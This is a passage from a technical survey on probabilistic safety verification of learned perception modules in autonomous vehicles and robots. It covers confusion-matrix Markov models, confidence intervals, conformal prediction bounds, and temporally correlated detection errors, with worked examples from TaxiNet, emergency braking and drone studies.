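The calculations treat the test images for each state as independent samples of what the camera will see in that state during operation, and assume that this distribution never changes. Dividing each row by its total corrects for having too many images of one state, but not for having too many of one kind within a state. If most pictures of a centred plane were taken in sunshine, the row mostly reflects performance in sunshine. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor system trained in summer and used in snow.

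The chain also treats all positions within a class as identical. In the taxiing model, a plane exactly on the line and a plane 1.5 metres away share a row of the confusion matrix, which contains their average error rate. An error of 10 centimetres counts if it crosses a class boundary, while an error of 3 metres may not count. TaxiNet's average position error is about 1.2 metres, so it will often report the wrong class when the plane is near a boundary. A controller that tends to hold the plane there will receive more wrong reports than the chain predicts.

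Narrower classes reduce this problem but need more data. The row for planes far to the left of the line is already based on only 398 images, and halving the width of every position and heading class would leave about a quarter as many images for each combination of position and heading. For object detectors, Mitra and colleagues describe a more selective refinement that uses a separate matrix for each range of distances. In the pedestrian example, the classifier could then have a higher error rate 55 cells away than at the stopping point.

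## Probability intervals for limited test data and new environments

A failure probability calculated from a confusion matrix can be too low for two reasons. The test set is finite, so the true error rates may be higher than the measured ones. Each measured rate is also an average over all the states in a class, and the module may do much worse in some of them. Analysts can allow for both by replacing each probability with an interval.

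### An error that never occurred in testing

Because TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 test images, Păsăreanu and colleagues gave this error a probability of exactly zero in their Markov chain. Yet if the true rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no such error in 2,101 independent images would be $(1-p)^{2101}$. That chance stays above 5 per cent for every rate below

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/2101} \approx 0.0014.$$

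If the error rate were 0.14 per cent, the one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit, the error would have a 76 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the next 1,000 images of a plane heading left.

The difference is small for this plane. Replacing the zero with 0.14 per cent raises the chance of starting with a left turn and then exceeding the heading limit from about 0.000005 to 0.0001, while the path through a right turn contributes 0.0098. If a system's other errors were rarer, an error not seen in testing could account for most of the risk.

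The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of errors. If the module made an error in $k$ of $n$ images, the upper limit is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would have probability $\alpha/2$. The lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more errors would have that probability, or zero if $k = 0$. For the error that TaxiNet never made in the test data, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 0.18 per cent. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the one-sided limit because only half of the 5 per cent goes to each end.

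The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate with at least the stated probability for every sample size. Statisticians often prefer narrower intervals, such as Wilson's. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) explain in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that these are unsuitable here because, with few data, they can miss the true rate more often than stated, especially when that rate is near zero.

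A model needs many such intervals, and all of them must contain the true probability. If each of $m$ intervals misses with probability at most $\alpha/m$, the chance that any of them misses is at most $\alpha$, even if the misses are correlated. Dividing an $\alpha$ of 5 per cent among 100 intervals raises the limit for TaxiNet's missing error only from 0.18 to 0.39 per cent.

### Interval Markov models

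An interval Markov model allows any transition probabilities within the given ranges, as long as the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to one. *DARSY* (2026), which presents a tool for building such models from data, describes them as a game between a strategy that picks the actions and an adversary that picks the probabilities. When the controller is fixed, only the adversary has choices left. A model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of safety the adversary can cause.

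Suppose a car hits an obstacle only if its detector misses it in three frames in a row, and the miss rate in each frame is between 5 and 15 per cent. The chance of a crash is then between $0.05^3$ and $0.15^3$, or 0.0125 and 0.34 per cent, so the upper bound is 27 times the lower bound, compared with three times for a single frame.

### Widening the intervals within each bin

A Clopper-Pearson interval covers only the average error rate in a class of states. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin for the differences between states. The paper's detector reports either an obstacle or nothing, and each data point pairs a true state with the detector's report.

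1. Divide the states into a set $S$ of bins, for example by distance to the obstacle. The bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of data points.
2. For each bin $s$, compute the Clopper-Pearson interval $[\underline{p}_s, \overline{p}_s]$ for the detection probability at confidence $1 - \alpha/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of bins.
3. Fit a logistic model, an S-shaped curve, to the whole data set to predict the detection probability $LR(x)$ in state $x$. Measure how much the curve varies within the bin,
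$$\delta_s = \max_{x \in s} LR(x) - \min_{x \in s} LR(x),$$
and widen the interval to $[\underline{p}_s - \delta_s,\ \overline{p}_s + \delta_s]$.
4. Combine the result with a model of the controller and the dynamics. For each cell of states and each report, that model lists every cell the car could reach next.

If the curve is right, the margin $\delta_s$ is large enough, because the average over a bin lies between the smallest and largest values in it, so no state can differ from the average by more than the gap between those values. The widened interval has to be cut off at 0 and 1, and the model-checking algorithms require its lower end to stay slightly above zero for every possible transition.

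The theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the collected data, the true probability of safety lies between the minimum and the maximum that the model checker returns. It assumes that the model of the controller and dynamics leaves out no possible movement, and that in every bin

$$\delta_s \ge \max_{x \in s} P_x - \min_{x \in s} P_x,$$

where $P_x$ is the true detection probability in state $x$.

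This inequality is the weak point because the confidence $1-\alpha$ doesn't account for a badly fitting curve. A logistic curve over distance either rises everywhere or falls everywhere, so if a detector fails only in a narrow range of distances, its performance could vary much more within a bin than the curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues say that the assumption largely held in their experiments and leave its theoretical analysis to future work.

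### Choosing the width of the bins

Widening a bin adds images, which narrows its Clopper-Pearson interval, but also requires a larger margin $\delta_s$. In the synthetic experiment below, the detection curve falls through 50 per cent at 35 metres. The following calculation uses that curve and assumes 10,000 images spread evenly over 100 metres and an overall $\alpha$ of 5 per cent. The figures are percentage points on either side of 50 per cent, for a bin centred on 35 metres in which the module detected the obstacle in half of the images.

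| Bin width | Limited data | Variation within the bin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 17.3 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 2 m | 11.7 | 5.0 | 17 |
| 5 m | 6.8 | 12.4 | 19 |
| 10 m | 4.5 | 24.5 | 29 |

With ten times as much data, the best width would be smaller. Narrower bins also make the model larger and slower to check.

### Emergency braking

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on an automatic emergency brake. The car approaches a stationary obstacle and must stop more than 5 metres from it. When the detector reports the obstacle, the controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking according to the time to collision and a warning index based on the braking distance. When the detector misses the obstacle, the car does not brake in that step. In the test runs, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20 metres per second.

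In one experiment, a weighted coin flip replaced the camera and network. The chance of detection at distance $x$ was $1/(1+e^{0.1(x-35)})$, so the true answer was known. In the other, the object detector YOLO11 was used to detect a red Toyota Prius in CARLA. A method passes if its interval contains the measured probability of safety.

| Model of the detector | Coin flip | YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Passed at every bin width | Passed at every bin width |
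| No margin for variation within bins | Passed only with very narrow bins | Passed only with narrow bins |
| Measured rates without confidence intervals | Failed with wider bins | Always failed |
| Confidence band of the logistic curve | Almost matched the true model | Failed with narrow bins |

The logistic curve did well on the coin flip because the true curve was logistic. Its failure with YOLO11 shows that the real detection curve has a different shape. The full method also uses a logistic fit to calculate $\delta_s$, but it can tolerate the wrong shape because it needs only a large enough value for the variation within each bin, even if the curve's height is wrong. In the coin-flip experiment, the full method still passed with only 70 per cent of the calculated margin.

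Passing is weak evidence that the intervals are useful, since an interval from 0 to 1 would always pass. Cleaveland and colleagues describe their intervals as quite conservative for wide bins. The braking system also performed poorly, and the car crashed in 330 of 500 runs with YOLO11. The method did not overstate the safety of this system, but the experiments don't show whether it could confirm that a safe system is safe.

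The data also violate the independence assumption behind the intervals. The 181,000 frames used to build the models with YOLO11 came from only 500 approaches at constant speed, so each approach contributed eight or nine similar frames to every 5-metre bin. If all the frames from one approach gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 500 per bin instead of about 4,300, and the intervals should be almost three times as wide.

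Engineers can estimate the chance of a crash at between 62 and 70 per cent from the 500 braking runs, without a model. The model is more useful when they want to try another controller, because they can reuse the same perception data. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a new controller changes how often the system visits each state but not the error rate in that state. This is only roughly true when states are grouped into bins, because a new controller can change which states the car visits within a bin. The margin $\delta_s$ is meant to cover this change.

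### Checking the model in another environment

A new environment, by contrast, changes the error rates. In the bright images of Watson and colleagues, TaxiNet classified a centred, straight plane correctly 964 times and as heading left 44 times. In the dark images, it classified the plane as heading left more often than it classified it correctly. No reasonable interval built from the bright images would include the error rates from the dark ones.

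Peper and colleagues therefore test whether a model built in an environment $E$ also fits a new environment $E'$. Three probabilities enter the argument:

- With confidence $1-\alpha$, the intervals contain the true error rates in $E$.
- Every system whose error rates lie in the intervals completes its task safely with probability at least $1-\beta$. A model checker computes this bound.
- After data from $E'$ have come in, the probability that the error rates in $E'$ lie in the intervals is $1-\gamma$.

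For the original environment, the result is the nested guarantee

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big[\Pr(\text{a run is safe in } E) \ge 1-\beta\big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee for the new environment $E'$ uses $1-\gamma$ in place of the confidence $1-\alpha$, because once the new rates lie in the intervals, it does not matter whether the old rates did. The confidence $1-\alpha$ is how often the method would succeed if someone repeated the data collection, while $1-\gamma$ is a posterior probability, the degree of belief after updating an earlier belief with data.

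A smaller $\alpha$ gives wider intervals. These are more likely to contain the new rates, but they also give the adversary more freedom, which lowers the safety bound. Peper and colleagues found this trade-off between safety and fit in both case studies.

The stated confidence is too high if the experiments followed the published pseudocode. The pseudocode divides $\alpha$ among the possible estimates in one state but not among the states. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 576 states, the intervals could be wrong in up to 29 states on average. The pseudocode also computes intervals only for estimates that occurred in the training data, so the problem of the unseen error returns unless the program handles those cases elsewhere.

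### Updating the belief

For each state, Peper and colleagues start from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which treats all possible sets of error probabilities as equally likely. They give each class of error a count of one and add the new observations. In their example, which has 11 classes, observed counts of 0, 3, 7, 11, 7 and then zeros become 1, 4, 8, 12, 8 and then ones. They draw many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution, and the share that falls inside the model's intervals is the posterior for that state.

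With only 28 observations, the starting belief still has considerable influence. The most common error made up 39 per cent of the observations, but its expected probability after the update is $12/39$, or 31 per cent.

Peper and colleagues take the median over all states to get a single figure for the system, rejecting the minimum because a few states with little data would dominate it. The median helps detect change, but it cannot serve as the $1-\gamma$ in the guarantee, which requires the rates to fit in every state at once. If each of 576 states had a posterior of 75 per cent, the chance that all of them fit would be about $10^{-72}$. A 95 per cent posterior for the whole model would need about 99.99 per cent in each state.

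### A waypoint task and a mountain car

In the first case study, a simulated agent had to come within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier behind the waypoint. The agent had access to its own position but only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. The model had 576 states, with 200 training estimates for each. Across ten starting positions, the lower bound on the probability of success ranged from 69 per cent far from the waypoint to 84 per cent close to it.

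Peper and colleagues then added a constant bias to the estimates and recorded 1,000 runs in each environment.

| Bias | Actual success rate | Median posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None (four data sets) | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The separation is perfect, but the test was easy because it left out the moderate changes an engineer would most need help with. Peper and colleagues excluded biases between 0 and 2.45 because they could not say whether those environments still matched the model.

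The safety bound also depends heavily on the size of the grid cells. In a separate test, the bound was 3.6 per cent with cells 1 unit wide, 6.7 per cent at 0.8, 69.5 per cent at 0.75 and 99.98 per cent at 0.5. The main experiment also used cells 0.5 units wide but found bounds of only 69 to 84 per cent, perhaps because the starting position differed. A low bound may therefore result more from a coarse grid than from a dangerous perception module.

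The second case study used a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A vision network estimated the car's position from noisy images, while the controller received the exact speed. With 1,008 states and 100 images in each, the model gave a 99.91 per cent chance of reaching the goal within 200 steps from two starting states. Both starting states were easy. In one, the car was 0.25 units from the goal and moving towards it at its top speed of 0.07 units per step. Peper and colleagues report the posterior only for images with the same noise level as the training images, so the only evidence about new environments comes from the waypoint task, which has no camera.

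### What a low posterior means

A low posterior means that the old safety proof does not carry over to the new environment. It does not mean that the system is unsafe there. Suppose the model allows detection rates between 90 and 97 per cent. Starting from a uniform belief, the update gives the following results for four invented data sets:

| Detections in the new environment | Posterior that the rate is between 90% and 97% |
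|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 86% |
| 80 of 100 | 0.1% |
| 10 of 10 | 40% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | Practically 0 |

The detector has become worse in the second row, and the third row has too few images to tell. In the last row the detector is almost certainly better than the model allows, yet the posterior is the lowest in the table. Engineers therefore need to look at the error rates and at which states do not fit the model.

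The posterior also limits the lower bound on the overall probability of a safe run. If the posterior for the whole model is 20 per cent and the safety bound is 99 per cent, a run in the new environment is safe with probability at least $0.2 \cdot 0.99$, or about 20 per cent.

If the new data are plentiful, engineers can use them to build new intervals and rerun the model checker, which gives a new bound whether the module has improved or worsened. Otherwise, they need more images, preferably from the states that matter most for safety. Peper and colleagues suggest focusing validation on the states with the most probability in the model checker's calculation.

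## Conformal prediction of perception error bounds

Interval Markov models describe how often a perception module errs, but a proof with reachable sets requires a bound on the size of the errors at every step of a run. Conformal prediction derives such a bound from recorded runs, along with the probability that a new run stays within it. The method makes no assumptions about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

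### Ranking the errors

Suppose engineers have recorded 19 drives and noted the largest perception error in each. A twentieth drive under the same conditions is no more likely than any other to contain the largest error of all twenty. So with probability at least 19/20, no error in the twentieth drive will exceed the largest error from the first 19, which serves as a 95 per cent bound.

With more data, the bound can be lower than the worst error on record. Take $N$ calibration scores, each measuring how badly the module did in one run, and sort them. A new score is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ possible ranks, so it is at most the $k$-th smallest calibration score with probability at least $k/(N+1)$. For a failure probability of at most $\alpha$, the smallest sufficient rank is

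$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With $N = 1{,}500$ calibration runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the product $(N+1)(1-\alpha)$ is 1,425.95, which rounds up to $k = 1{,}426$, so the bound is the 1,426th smallest score. If $k$ exceeds $N$, the bound is infinite. A finite bound that fails in at most one run in a million therefore needs at least 999,999 calibration runs.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new run with any calibration run does not change the runs' joint distribution. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but a drive in snow is not exchangeable with calibration drives in summer. The calibration runs must also be separate from the training data, because a network's errors on its training images tend to be smaller than its errors on new images.

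The 95 per cent coverage is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. By chance, some sets contain few bad runs and yield a bound that is too low. With 1,500 runs, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points across calibration sets, so it usually lies between 94 and 96 per cent.

### One bound for a whole run

A safety proof requires the perception error bound to hold at every step, and a separate 95 per cent bound for each step does not ensure this. Successive steps of one run are also not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. Conformal prediction avoids both problems if each run counts as a single data point.

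The simplest score for a run is its largest error, but the resulting bound is the same at every step, so it must be loose enough to cover the worst one. A union bound gives each step its own limit. It splits $\alpha$ evenly across the $T$ steps, as with the intervals of a Markov model, so each limit may fail with probability $\alpha/T$. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and 90 steps, that is one run in 1,800.

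Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid this division. They give step $t$ a weight $w_t$ and score the whole run by

$$R = \max(w_1 e_1, \dots, w_T e_T),$$

where $e_t$ is the size of the error at step $t$. If $C$ is the conformal bound for $R$, then $e_t \le C/w_t$ at all steps together with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Steps where errors tend to be large receive small weights and therefore looser limits. An optimisation program chooses the weights on one part of the calibration data, and the remaining runs determine $C$.

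The bounds were tested on predictions of pedestrians' paths and a fighter jet's altitude, with a coverage target of 95 per cent. The weighted bounds covered 95.6 and 95.3 per cent of runs, respectively. The union bound covered over 99 per cent in both cases, but its error limits were wider than necessary.

Perception errors often depend more on where a vehicle is than on how long it has been moving. If one car reaches a bend where perception is difficult at step 20 and another reaches it at step 35, a time-based error bound must be loose at both steps for both cars. A state-dependent bound can be loose in the bend and tighter elsewhere.

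The table compares the methods with 1,500 calibration runs of 90 steps each and $\alpha = 0.05$. The last row splits $\alpha$ evenly and assumes that every run visits every region.

| Method | What the limit depends on | Rank of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error of the run | Nothing | 1,426th |
| Union bound over steps | Time | None, the bound is infinite |
| Time-weighted score | Time | 1,426th |
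| Seven state regions | True state | 1,491st in each region |

Only nine scores lie above the 1,491st, so a few extreme runs largely determine each regional bound. The regional method is worthwhile only if errors differ enough between regions to outweigh this sensitivity to extreme runs.

### State-dependent bounds in a reachability proof

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) introduced the regional method. In their later paper on state-dependent conformal prediction, Geng and colleagues extended it to regions in several dimensions. The procedure has three steps:

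1. Divide the state space into boxes $S_1, \dots, S_M$ and split the allowed failure probability among them, so that $\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_M = \alpha$.
2. For each region, find the largest error that each calibration run made while it was there. Compute the conformal bound $\eta_i$ of these scores at level $\alpha_i$.
3. Compute the reachable sets, allowing every error up to $\eta_i$ whenever the true state is in $S_i$.

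This gives a perception contract in which $M(x)$ contains all estimates within $\eta_i$ of the true value. The probability is for conformance over a whole run, as the safety proof requires.

Let $E_i$ be the event that the error exceeds $\eta_i$ at some moment when the state is in $S_i$. Conformal prediction ensures that $P(E_i) \le \alpha_i$, so the probability that any of these events occurs is at most $\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_M = \alpha$. If none occurs, all errors stay within the limits used in step 3, and the true state stays inside the reachable sets. If these sets avoid all unsafe states, the run is therefore safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

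The bound is often looser than necessary, because a run that never enters a region can't violate that region's limit. If half of all runs enter a region with $\alpha_i = 0.01$, at most 0.5 per cent of runs violate its limit, but the sum still includes the full 1 per cent.

A genetic algorithm chooses the region boundaries. It starts with 1,000 random partitions, keeps the half with the lowest loss, and combines and randomly alters these to produce new partitions. It repeats this for 100 generations. The loss penalises large error bounds, especially in regions that runs visit often and at early steps, where uncertainty has more time to grow. The algorithm can also choose the values of $\alpha_i$. Geng and colleagues use one set of runs to choose the regions and another to compute the bounds.

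Using regions slows the reachability analysis. When a reachable set overlaps two regions, the verification tool Verisig must analyze each part separately with its own error bound, which increases the number of branches. Geng and colleagues therefore group nearby branches and enclose each group in one larger set.

### Results for two simulated cars

The first test used the same mountain-car problem as Peper and colleagues. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images in 4,000 simulated runs of 90 steps. The regional method used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds, and 2,000 to test them. The size in the table is the sum of the reachable sets' widths over all steps. The regional results use an even split of $\alpha$.

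| Method | Total size | Test coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Four regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Best time-weighted bound | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21 per cent smaller than with the best time-weighted bound, but took over five times as long to compute. The limited numbers of calibration and test runs could explain the difference in coverage. Splitting $\alpha$ unevenly made almost no difference with seven regions.

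Geng and colleagues used the same blur in the calibration runs and the test runs, so their experiment does not show what happens when conditions change after calibration. They present the blur as a test of distribution shift because the network had trained on sharp images.

In the second test, a model racing car took a corner using laser scans. Its perception module combines a network with a particle filter. With nine regions and an uneven split of $\alpha$, the reachable sets had a total area of 2.456 square metres, compared with 2.469 for the time-weighted bound with the smallest sets. Coverage was 97.5 per cent, against 94.6 per cent for that time-weighted bound. The proof guaranteed that the car stayed at least 20.95 centimetres from the wall, while no time-weighted bound guaranteed more than 19.99.

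A gain of one centimetre is small. All the cars started close together with the same throttle, so they probably reached the corner at similar times. A time-based bound could then capture most of the same pattern.

Merging branches mattered more. Lowering the limit from 300 branches per step to 100 cut the analysis from 213 hours to 109 and guaranteed the same distance from the wall. With a limit of 25, the analysis took 49 hours but guaranteed a distance of only 9 centimetres.

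### Calibrated boxes around obstacles

These bounds cover errors in the car's estimate of its own state, but not obstacles that the detector misses. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calibrates an obstacle detector for a robot that walks through rooms full of chairs. A pretrained network draws a box around each chair it detects, and the calibration moves every face of every box outwards by the same distance.

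Each room has one score, which is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover every visible chair from all 2,000 sampled robot positions. The calibration set contained 400 simulated rooms, and the target was to cover all visible chairs in at least 85 per cent of new rooms. The resulting enlargement was 0.75 metres.

Dixit and colleagues also guarded against an unlucky calibration set. The usual formula selects the 341st smallest of 400 scores, but the true coverage would then fall below the 85 per cent target for almost half of all calibration sets. Reaching 85 per cent with 99 per cent confidence requires selecting roughly the 357th.

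This approach can handle missed objects, which the fixed error limits of robust control cannot. If the detector misses a chair, the score is how much another box must be enlarged to cover it. If there is no other box, the score is infinite. Conformal prediction can still give a finite bound if infinite scores are rare enough.

Boxes this large would block many routes if the robot relied on a single view. But if the boxes from every position cover the chairs, so does their overlap. The robot therefore treats a place as occupied only if every view so far has marked it occupied, and the blocked area shrinks as the robot moves. A planner keeps the robot inside space known to be free and rules out states from which a collision would be unavoidable.

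Calibrating on the worst position in each room also keeps the guarantee valid when the planner changes. For comparison, Dixit and colleagues calibrated a detector on errors averaged over positions, which gave an enlargement of only 0.05 metres. They tested both calibrations in new simulated rooms, then changed how strongly the planner favoured routes towards the goal.

| Calibration | Planner setting | Rooms with a missed obstacle | Rooms with a collision |
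|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | Original | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | Changed | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position | Original | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | Changed | 2% | 0% |

A real four-legged robot then walked through 30 arrangements of chairs. It was safe in 27 of them with the worst-position calibration, but collided in half with the averaged version. The 27 safe runs are consistent with the promised 85 per cent, but also with a true rate as low as 76 per cent (the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence). The real rooms were not exchangeable with the calibration rooms, because they contained four to eight chairs rather than one to five. The trials show that the method can work somewhat outside its assumptions, but they do not confirm the guarantee.

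The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still and that the robot knows its own position. It covers only the 2,000 sampled positions, because checking every possible position would be infeasible.

### Planning with conformal bounds in 2025 and 2026

Some robots must keep different distances from different objects, such as 1 metre from a tree and 3 metres from a car. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025) give each cell of the robot's map a set of possible labels. The planner assumes the label that requires the greatest distance. If this leaves no route, the robot explores until it has better information.

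Sundarsingh and colleagues score each calibration environment by the worst labelling error over all possible paths, which they approximate with a finite number of paths. Their guarantee does not cover objects within sensor range that return no measurement, because the map marks those places as free.

*CoSMO* (2026) extends conformal maps to kinds of objects the robot first encounters during operation. Online calibration lowered its collision measure from 13.1 to 9.8 per cent with the same vision model. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges ellipsoids around detected obstacles until they cover the true points, then passes them to a safety controller. Other controllers use conformal sets as shields that block potentially unsafe commands.

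The most detailed of these studies, *KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026), concerns flight through smoke and fog. It calibrates a safety margin around the walls on a laser-based map. The method sorts the view in each direction into one of four visibility classes, each with its own margin, by comparing the number of laser pulses that return with the number expected from the map.

The target was to cover 90 per cent of unsafe map cells. On recordings from a ground robot in smoke, a single margin for all conditions covered 87.3 per cent in the foggiest quarter of the data and 91.3 per cent in the clearest. Separate margins for different conditions covered 90.0 per cent overall. The uncertainty interval for the single margin's coverage in the foggiest quarter runs from 82.6 to 91.5 per cent, which includes the target, so the shortfall could be due to chance.

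Kim and Kim also tested how well planners keep drones outside such margins. In 189 matched pairs of simulated flights, a standard planner entered the forbidden zone in 27, while a planner that always allowed for braking distance did so in 8. The braking planner also reached slightly more goals, 132 against 126. The simulation replayed zones computed in advance, so these flights did not test perception.

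The coverage guarantee applies to individual map cells, and Kim and Kim point out that it gives no bound for a whole flight. Errors along the drone's route may also be larger than average, because the planner routes the drone through gaps in the map, and some of those gaps appear only because the laser overestimated the distance to a wall.

### When the guarantee fails

A 95 per cent guarantee can hold even if all the failures occur in the same kind of run. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a medical prediction that is right for 95 per cent of patients but wrong for every patient under 25. State-dependent regions do not solve this, because each region's bound also holds only on average over runs.

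Barber and colleagues cite a proof that, without assumptions about the data, guaranteeing coverage for every individual value of a continuous input requires intervals of infinite expected length. They also prove a result for a weaker guarantee. Without such assumptions, to guarantee 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least 10 per cent of cases, a method needs intervals about as wide as those of an ordinary 99.5 per cent bound.

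Engineers can instead choose the important groups in advance and calibrate each one separately, as Kim and Kim did with visibility. The coverage guarantee applies only to the groups they choose. In simulation, the same visibility classes gave 96.4 per cent coverage in a tunnel but 87.7 per cent in caves.

When the environment changes, new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the stated probability no longer applies. Changing the controller has the same effect because it leads the vehicle to different states. Geng and colleagues collected all their runs with the controller they were verifying, so if engineers retune it because the reachable sets are too large, they need new runs. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which plans with a learned model of camera images, keeps the robot close to its calibration data but still has to assume that errors in operation are exchangeable with those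 in calibration.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem with pedestrians who react to a car. The car's plan depends on the safety margin, the margin depends on how pedestrians behave, and their behaviour depends on the plan. Before each change of plan, the method widens the margin in proportion to the size of the change, then collects new runs and recalibrates. This requires a known limit on how strongly a change of plan can affect the pedestrians. To apply this method to perception errors, engineers would need a Lipschitz constant for the error, as in robust control.

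## Errors that persist over time and depend on the controller

Many safety calculations multiply single-frame error rates, which is valid only if an error in one frame does not make an error in the next more likely. The calculation is invalid when errors are temporally correlated in this way, as when a detector that has just missed a pedestrian will probably miss the same pedestrian again. The controller can affect both the rate and the correlation of errors, because it determines what is in the camera's view next and for how long.

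### Ten missed frames in a row

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in ten successive frames is $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$. Now suppose that after each miss, another follows with probability 0.9. A Markov chain with two states describes this detector:

| | Next frame missed | Next frame detected |
|---|---|---|
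| This frame missed | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| This frame detected | 0.011 | 0.989 |

The overall miss rate determines the second row. For the rate to stay at 10 per cent, gaps must begin as often as they end, so $0.9\,q = 0.1 \cdot 0.1$, which gives $q \approx 0.011$. The chance of ten misses in a row is now

$$0.1 \cdot 0.9^{9} \approx 0.039.$$

At ten frames per second, with a pedestrian always in view, this detector begins a run of ten or more missed frames about every 26 seconds, while the detector with independent misses does so once in 35 years. Both get the same score on a test that only counts missed frames.

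A faster camera does not help much either. At twenty frames per second, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a whole second would fall to $10^{-20}$ if misses were independent. But if gaps in detection still last one second on average, the probability that one miss follows another rises to 0.95, and the chance of twenty misses in a row is still 3.8 per cent.

Correlation between misses can also make a system safer. If a single miss within ten frames were enough to cause an accident, independent misses would cause an accident 65 per cent of the time and the persistent ones only 19 per cent, because the same number of misses falls into fewer groups. In the pedestrian example of Badithela and colleagues, a car that must brake at every step does better when the classifier repeats its answers.

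*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) varied the frequency and length of detection gaps separately in a driving simulator. When the car followed another vehicle, raising the detection rate above about 75 per cent prevented no further collisions, and the length of the gaps mattered much more. In a scenario with a jaywalking pedestrian, the detector saw the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker often failed to link the detections between frames and treated the pedestrian as a new object. When this happened about half the time, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Frequent brief errors can therefore be dangerous when the controller needs several good frames in a row.

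A safety argument needs a step from errors in single frames to dangerous sequences of frames. *The missing link* (2021) makes this step explicit with a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence in terms of frame-level errors. The formula may differ between conditions. Rain, for instance, can cause repeated errors in locating an oncoming car, which lead to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn.

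### Why errors persist

Successive images are similar, and a network usually gives similar outputs for similar images, so an error in one frame tends to recur in the next. A lorry that hides a cyclist in one frame still hides most of the cyclist a tenth of a second later. Glare and objects unlike anything in the training data also persist from frame to frame.

Filters also add correlation between errors over time. If a filter averages the last ten estimates, two successive outputs share nine of their ten inputs, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9 even when the original errors are independent. The filter reduces independent errors by a factor of about three but leaves a constant bias unchanged.

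The most direct evidence from recorded drives comes from object tracking. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a distant black car in the KITTI driving data that a laser-based detector lost for three frames and then found again. They calculate the probability that the car is still there in two ways, starting from 99.9 per cent and assuming a 5 per cent miss rate. If misses are independent, three in a row have a probability of only 0.0125 per cent, and the probability that the car is still there drops to 11 per cent. If the car can become undetectable for a while, with that effect halving each frame, three misses have a probability of about 0.7 per cent, and the probability that the car is still there drops only to 87.5 per cent.

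False detections also persist. In another scene, the detector repeatedly mistook a group of objects, including a bicycle, a signpost and poles, for a vehicle. In a simplified calculation, a tracker that treats detections as independent assigns a 99.8 per cent probability to an object being real after four detections that each have only a 15 per cent chance of being genuine.

Motro and Ghosh tested their tracker on ten scenes with 281 vehicles and three combinations of sensors and detectors. Removing its memory for false detections lowered the standard accuracy score by 5 to 14 points, whereas removing its memory for misses lowered it by at most 1.3. The tracker handles occlusion, one of the main causes of long gaps in detection, separately, so misses may persist more often than the smaller drop suggests.

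### Sensors that fail together

Engineers often combine a camera with a laser scanner (lidar) so that one can detect what the other misses. If their misses were independent, the chance that both miss an object would be the product of their miss rates. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on 187,544 labelled objects from real drives. Their counts allow a comparison:

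| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

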